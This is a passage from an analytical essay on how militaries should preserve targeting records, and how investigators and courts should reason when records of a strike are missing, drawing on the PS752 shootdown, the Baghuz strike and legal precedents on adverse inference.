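The contract needs to settle this before the first strike. It should give the force ownership of the logs and a regular export in a format that other software can open, so that investigators are not left with a memory stick full of digits, as the Sorgdrager commission was. It should also require the supplier to obey a hold, keep old versions of its models and make an engineer available to explain them. These duties have to continue after the contract ends or another company buys the supplier.

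A company can fairly object that its models contain trade secrets. An investigator could inspect the models on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement and take away only the test results. This protects the secrets less than refusing access would, but a company that sells software for choosing targets should expect somebody to examine it after a strike goes wrong.

Forces can also test their archives in peacetime. Once a year, an inspector could pick an old strike at random and ask for every record of it, including those held by allies and suppliers. The inspector would time the search and compare the records found with the list of copies. If a force cannot find the video of a routine strike within a week, it is unlikely to do better when a strike has killed civilians and the staff who filed the video have left.

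## What can be concluded when records are missing

When a search turns up no record of a strike, an investigator has to find out why before drawing any conclusion. The software may never have made the record, an enemy may have destroyed it, staff may have lost it, or somebody may be hiding it. The search may also have been poor, as with the Hawija video that had been reported as overwritten.

### Four kinds of gap

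| Kind of gap | How it could arise in the invented strike | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Never made | The software did not save the officer's screen | The same version saves no screenshots on other vehicles |
| Lost to enemy action | The explosion at 14:25 destroyed the vehicle's disks | A loss report, pictures of the wreck, and neighbours' logs that show contact ending at 14:25 |
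| Lost through neglect | A soldier reused the drone's memory card the next day | A flight log showing another flight with the same card, and a unit habit of reusing cards |
| Withheld or destroyed on purpose | An officer deleted a neighbouring vehicle's copy after hearing of civilian deaths | A deletion entry under that officer's name, or a message telling someone to delete the file |

Jamming is not in the table because it does not erase records. If a brigade still blames jamming for a missing record a week after the link returned, it has to explain what happened to the original.

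A gap record is an entry stating that recording or transmission stopped, when, and for what known reason. The command vehicle could have written this one:

> 13:50:20. No contact with headquarters. Radio noise 30 decibels above normal on both channels. Local recording continues. Last record confirmed by headquarters: 212.

Thirty decibels is a thousandfold increase in power. Others can check the measurement in the entry, whereas "jammed" would be only the writer's conclusion. By making the entry, the brigade also commits itself to having made records after 13:50, so nobody can later claim the recorder was off.

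The command vehicle could not record its own destruction, but a neighbouring unit on the short-range link could have written "14:25, command vehicle stopped answering; 14:31, seen burning". From that entry, headquarters could have told when the attack replaced jamming as the cause of the silence.

Radio measurements help check a claim of jamming. A jammed receiver usually picks up strong noise, while one with a broken antenna picks up very little. An overloaded network still carries some messages, but late. These signs are not conclusive, since a jammer that transmits in short bursts can look like a poor connection.

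Investigators can better test a claim of jamming by checking whether neighbouring units also lost contact. If every vehicle in the area lost headquarters at 13:50, the claim is well supported. If only the command vehicle did, the investigator should look for a local cause, such as a faulty radio or a hill in the way. An outage limited to one vehicle needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied.

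For destroyed equipment, the unit's loss report should give the time, place, cause and serial numbers. A report written before the first complaint of civilian deaths is more convincing than one written afterwards. Serial numbers matter because a disk listed as destroyed may later turn up in a repair shop.

A short calculation shows how much the neighbours' records can change the result:

*odds of deliberate removal after finding the gap = odds before × (chance of such a gap if somebody removed the records ÷ chance of it if nobody did)*

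Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 20 that somebody removed the brigade's records, and assumes that removing them would certainly leave a gap. If 80% of vehicles in the area lost their records for the same hour, the odds rise only to 1 to 16, or about 6%. If only 2% did, the odds rise to 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. Nobody can measure the starting odds in a real case. Even 71% is far short of the proof needed in a criminal case, and it is only the probability that somebody removed the records, not evidence of what they contained.

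### The failed call before Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack. Iran's final accident report, issued in March 2021, blamed the unit's operator for mistaking the airliner for a hostile target. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) compared that account with public and classified information.

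According to Iran's report, the operator tried to describe the target to a coordination centre at 06:14:19, but the message did not get through and was not in the centre's recordings. At 06:14:39 he fired without the approval that the rules required. The Canadian team could not confirm that he had tried to call the centre.

| Possible reason the centre had no recording | Evidence that would support it |
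|---|---|
| The operator never called | The missile unit's own recorder shows no transmission |
| Jamming blocked the call | The unit's recorder shows the call, and nearby receivers show strong noise |
| The network was overloaded | Other units' messages arrived late or not at all in the same minutes |
| Somebody deleted the recording | The centre's files have a break or a missing number |

An Iranian general first suggested that the network was either overloaded or jammed. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely. Tehran's military prosecutor also said there was no solid evidence that anyone had disrupted the defence network. The Canadians argued that an outage should have affected other missile operators too, and Iran had not reported any such problems. That is a sensible test, but a fault in one radio would have affected only one unit, and the Canadians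 cite no logs from the others.

Iran gave no access to the missile unit's recorders and left the military's conduct out of its accident investigation. The recorders could have shown whether the unit was on standby until 06:07, as Iran claims. The Canadians found that hard to believe on a night of maximum alert. Four airliners had taken off between 05:00 and 05:39. If the unit was already operating, its operator probably reported some of them, and his commanders could have noticed that his display was 105 degrees off. If its radar was off, he had nothing to report. The Canadian finding that commanders "very likely" missed numerous chances to correct the error therefore depends partly on when the unit began operating, and only Iran has the data to confirm that.

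Bulldozers cleared the crash site within hours, and most of the wreckage was gone by 10 January. Officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane, although the same general later admitted he had known that a target was hit. Confusion after the crash is unlikely to explain all of this. Canada had its own interest, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, but Iran could have answered much of Canada's criticism by producing the recordings.

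### An argument for an adverse inference

An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have harmed the party that controlled it. Applied to an army's missing targeting log, the argument runs as follows:

1. The log existed.
2. The army controlled it, and the victims had no access to it.
3. The army knew, or should have known, that a review might need it.
4. Neither enemy action nor another innocent cause adequately explains its absence.
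5. The log would have helped to settle a disputed fact.
6. Parties usually produce records that help their case.
7. The log therefore probably contained something unfavourable to the army on that fact.

Victims may be able to prove that a missing log existed if an outside custodian holds its hash. If the software never kept a log, there are no contents to infer, and victims have to argue that the army should have kept one.

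The weakest premise is that parties produce records that help their case. An army may withhold a log that would clear its officers because the log also reveals an intelligence source, or it may fail to find the log. The inference that a missing log is unfavorable to the army is much stronger when the army has already disclosed equally secret records that support its account.

### How courts treat missing evidence

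The International Court of Justice (1949) faced a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The judges refused to shift the burden of proof to Albania merely because it controlled the waters. But that control made direct proof hard to get, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

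The court then concluded from several facts, taken together, that Albania must have known about the minelaying. Albania watched the channel closely, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it held no inquiry.

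*Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* expresses doubt that indirect evidence of this sort could make one state responsible to another. The majority was also cautious about missing documents. When Britain withheld some of its naval orders, citing secrecy, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves supported. Under this approach, a missing targeting log would be weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger evidence if someone had ordered files deleted, or if every other vehicle in the brigade had kept its log.

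The European Court of Human Rights goes further when only the authorities know what happened. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), where a man had died in police custody, it required the state to give a satisfactory and convincing explanation. In *Akkum and Others v. Turkey* (2005), it extended this reasoning to people found dead in an area that state forces exclusively controlled. The reasoning only partly fits an air strike, because the army alone knows what is in its targeting file but may not control the town it bombed.

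Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence in federal civil cases. It applies when a party should have preserved data for a lawsuit but lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The judge may presume that the data were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them.

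Under a similar rule, a court would not draw an inference from the shelling of the command vehicle. If a soldier carelessly reused the drone's memory card despite a hold order, the court could give the claimants some help, such as letting them present evidence about the loss. If an officer wiped the card to keep the video from them, the court could presume that the video was unfavourable.

### When the loss is innocent or the defendant is one officer

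A fair rule would require a force to explain any gap in its records, and would count the gap against the force only if the explanation fails. The force should have to explain because it holds the loss reports and the neighbouring units' logs. Jamming and shelling are ordinary in war, so counting every gap against a force would cast the most suspicion on the units under the heaviest attack. But if gaps had no consequences, a force could benefit from losing its records.

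When records are lost through poor preparation, a court can hold the state responsible for failing to preserve evidence without guessing what the missing records contained. If the army kept its only copy in one vehicle, that proves carelessness, but it doesn't show what the officer saw. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in Jaloud v. the Netherlands, ruling against the state over its investigation and not over the shooting itself.

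A more serious objection arises in a criminal trial, where the state's failure to keep the log cannot replace proof of the officer's guilt. The officer who approved the strike on Building 14 did not choose where the army kept its copies, and the lost log might have shown that the screen labelled the building an empty depot. Articles 66 and 67 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, require the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and protect the accused from having to disprove it.

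*Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) shows how lost evidence can hurt a defendant. Police failed to refrigerate clothing that might have cleared Larry Youngblood of a sexual assault. The US Supreme Court held that this did not violate his rights, because he had not shown that the police acted in bad faith. A DNA test cleared him in 2000.

In the PS752 case, a recording of the failed call would have supported part of the operator's account, although he still fired without approval. Iran's refusal to release the recorders may justify an inference against Iran, for example that they contain evidence of failures higher up, but not an inference that the operator never called.

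If an officer personally deletes a log, the deletion can be evidence against that officer. The prosecutor still has to prove who deleted it and why, and must separately prove the crime.

### Late reports and cameras turned away

On 18 March 2019, an American strike near Baghuz, Syria, hit civilians during an Islamic State attack on the Syrian Democratic Forces, an American ally. Common Dreams (2022) reports that an initial battle assessment estimated around 70 deaths. The New York Times reported the strike in November 2021 and, according to Human Rights Watch (2022), documented steps people within the Defense Department took to cover up the harm. Shiel writes in *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* that someone had flagged the strike as a possible war crime.

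In December 2021 the newspaper described Talon Anvil, the special operations cell behind the strike. Former military officials said that as complaints about civilian deaths grew, the cell began turning drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact, so that there would be no video of the result.

If that is true, the cell deliberately prevented a record from being made. A log of where each camera pointed might expose this, but a hash chain would not, because nobody deleted or changed anything. A crew could have a good reason to look away once, such as checking another threat, so an investigator would need to compare many strikes. If other units' cameras left the target in 3 of 100 strikes and this cell's did so in 40 of 100, the cell would need to explain the difference.

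The Army's account of Baghuz is very different. General Michael Garrett's team examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. His two-page summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), finds no violation of the law of war. According to the summary, the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas and, through no fault of his own, relied on data that were "not fully accurate". Garrett confirmed many delays in reporting the deaths but found no evidence that anyone had delayed the reports to conceal what happened.

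An unnamed person quoted by Common Dreams rejected the word "delayed" and said, "We believe there was no reporting." Garrett wrote that somebody raised possible civilian deaths immediately after the strikes and that the military's review process began. But he found that staff never completed the steps needed to include the case in reports to Congress. So there may have been an early internal report, even though Congress received none through that process. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wrote in a memo quoted by VOA that a timely review could have prevented the impression that the department was not taking the deaths seriously.

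Garrett had access to secret material that journalists lacked, which is a good reason to take his findings seriously. Yet Army Times' *Four-star to review 2019 Syria strike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reports that he had led Army Central Command until ten days before the strike. A reviewer from outside the military would have been easier to trust, though Garrett's former post doesn't prove he was biased. CIVIC (2022), a group that works to protect civilians in conflict, asked the Pentagon to publish the full review. Without the review, outsiders cannot tell which data were wrong or where they came from.

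Garrett rejected the newspaper's allegations only in relation to the 18 March strikes, so his findings do not settle whether the cell turned cameras away on other days. Although 29 hours of video survived, the summary does not identify which cameras were pointed at the strike area at impact. The public evidence firmly establishes that reporting was delayed, but whether anyone deliberately concealed information is still disputed.

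### What outside evidence can establish

Outsiders can often reconstruct an attack without the force's help.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | What the site looked like before, and roughly when the damage appeared | Clouds block the view, and a roof hides the people under it |
| Bystander video | The place, time and order of explosions | People often start filming after the first one |
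| Weapon fragments | The type of weapon, and sometimes its maker | Somebody may have moved them, and several forces may use the same weapon |
| Witnesses | Who was in the building and what they were doing | Memories can be wrong, and residents cannot see inside a command post |

Outside evidence was very useful in the PS752 case. Researchers at Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, matched a resident's video with satellite pictures to locate the missile's explosion. Security cameras recorded two launches about 30 seconds apart, which agrees with the times Iran later gave. Debris in photographs closely resembled the missile type Iran eventually named, though nobody could confirm where the pictures came from because the photographers had not come forward. Iran admitted responsibility on the third day. But this evidence could not show what was on the operator's display or whether he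 called his commanders.

The same limit applies to most strikes, because different decisions can lead to the same explosion. If Building 14 is hit, the software may have recommended it with no warning, or it may have recommended Building 9 and the officer overruled it. Residents' footage would look the same in both cases. At Minab, researchers used open sources to identify 157 of the dead, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, but a list of victims cannot show what Maven recommended.

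Outside evidence can still help show what an officer should have known. If a commercial satellite image from the week before the strike showed tents and washing lines beside Building 14, a reviewer could ask why nobody had looked at it. To prove the officer did look at it, the reviewer would need a record from inside the force or a witness who was there.

### What could survive of the invented strike

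The table below applies these limits to the seven review questions. The vehicle's log contains the text of the recommendation, the estimate and the approval, a list of the files opened, and a hash of the video. The 400-byte record is the short decision record that the software would send first over a slow link, including its three hashes. In the last column, nothing on the brigade's machines survives and everyone in the command vehicle is dead. Headquarters' own files and evidence from outside the force are available in every case.

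If an answer is missing, the attack at 14:25 is enough to explain why, unless other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer should not assume that the missing answer would have counted against the officer, but can ask the army why it had no other copy.

| Review question | Only the vehicle's log survives | Only the 400-byte record survives | Nothing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the weapon hit, and whom did it harm? | Partly: the log gives the intended target, and outside evidence shows the harm | Partly, in the same way | Partly: outside evidence only |
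| What did the brigade think the building was, and why? | Mostly: the label and its sources, but not the video itself | No, though headquarters may have the old database entry | No, with the same exception |
| What data did the software have, and what did it recommend? | Mostly: the text inputs and the output | No, but the hashes could identify surviving copies | No |
| Who approved the strike, under what authority, and what had that person seen? | Mostly: the officer, the order and the files opened, but not what people said aloud | Partly: the officer and the order only | No: a duty roster could only suggest a name |
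| What civilian harm and military advantage did the approver expect? | Harm: yes, with the assumptions. Advantage: only if the officer wrote it down | Harm: three casualties, without the assumptions. Advantage: no | No |
| Which checks did the staff make, and which others did they have time for? | Mostly: the logged checks and the four minutes available | No: the no-strike list's hash identifies the version, not whether anyone checked it | No |
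| Did the attack match the approval, and did a warning arrive before 14:11? | Mostly: a reviewer can compare the target with the damage and read any logged warning | Partly: the coordinates and any objection before approval | No, though headquarters' log would show any warning it tried to send |
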